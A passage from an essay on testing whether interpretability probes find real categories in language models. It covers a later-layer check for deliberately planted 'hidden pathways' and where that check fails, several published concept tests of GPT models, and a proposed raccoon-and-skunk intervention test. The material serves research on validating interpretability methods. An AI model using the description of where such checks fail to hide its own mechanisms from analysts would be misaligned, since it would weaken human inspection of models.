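A check on later layers worked better. Liu and Chen recorded the range of values each later unit takes when the model gives the same answer without an intervention. They then repeated the intervention while forcing every unit to stay within its range, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer was lost, relative to its typical preference. If the typical preference is 4, an intervention produces 5, and only 1 remains under the restriction, the measure is (5 − 1)/4 = 1, which would be a strong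 sign of a hidden pathway. The check reached an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways caused unusual activity in single units. When only the combination of units was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models, and more elaborate versions of the check helped only in some cases.

The problem is worst for methods that search for an intervention with the desired effect. When the planted pathways were easily visible, one such method relied mainly on them in 81% to 100% of its successes in the pronoun task. An ordinary CAV should be less vulnerable, because the analyst calculates it from examples without looking at the model's output.

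Hidden pathways may also be rare in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in single units. The figure was about 30% for one set of verb agreement tests in Qwen2.5-7B, but for those tests Liu and Chen had deliberately kept the search from using the direction that normally carries the information. The check often misses unusual combinations of activity, so the low figures don't rule out hidden pathways that depend on them.

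### Drawing the right inferences

Changing a single answer is a limited use of a category. On the theory-based account, someone who has the category "raccoon" can also use it to infer, for example, what an animal's young will look like and whether dyeing its fur changes what it is. Freiesleben's functional role also requires more than a single answer, since a child has learned addition only if she can solve problems she hasn't seen before.

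Sam Musker and Ellie Pavlick tested something similar in 2023 with words for artefacts, such as "mop", "pencil" and "whistle". They gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 stories that Sergio Chaigneau and colleagues had used in a 2004 study of people. According to the theory behind that study, an object's structure and what someone does with it are the immediate causes of its function, while its maker's intention and its user's goal are more distant causes. The theory predicts that people will ignore the distant causes if they know the immediate ones in full, and otherwise use them to fill the gaps. For example, a stick with a bundle of cloth on the end can mop a floor whatever its maker intended.

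Musker and Pavlick asked GPT-3 and GPT-4 what would happen, what the object's function was and what to call it. They found evidence of the proposed causal structure in GPT-4's answers but not in GPT-3's. Both models are long out of date. The published stories may also have been in GPT-4's training data, and we can't tell from its answers which activations produced them.

Yetman describes a test by Roma Patel and Pavlick that makes memorization less likely. They gave a language model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. They then rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model did about as well, at 36%, but scored only 13% when the names were shuffled at random. It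 apparently used the relations between colours instead of recalling pairs. However, these are relations of similarity, and the relation between a raccoon's parents and its kind is not.

Keil's story about the disguised raccoon could serve as a test of whether a probe has found a category of this sort. The analyst would first need versions in which parentage and appearance vary independently. They would then change the model's activations for one fact at a time and ask questions about the animal. If the model treats animals as Keil's older children did, the results for the disguised raccoon should look like this:

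| Change to the activations | Kind of animal | What its young will look like | What it looks like now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents become skunks | skunk | skunks | no change |
| Appearance becomes a raccoon's | no change | no change | raccoon |
| Kind becomes skunk | skunk | skunks | no change |

The last row tests the probe's own direction. If adding it changes the answer about the animal's kind but not the answer about its young, the direction may only affect which name the model produces. The first row tests whether the model derives the kind from the parents, so the "raccoon" probe's score in later layers should also change. The pattern should differ for a coffeepot turned into a bird feeder. If the story fully describes the object's present structure and use, changing the model's representation of its original purpose should have little effect.

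The analyst would also need the usual controls, including random vectors, probes for unrelated facts and a check for unusual activity in later layers. Even then, the test works only for models that can answer varied questions. With a network that only classifies photographs, the analyst can at most show that a category affects which class the network outputs.
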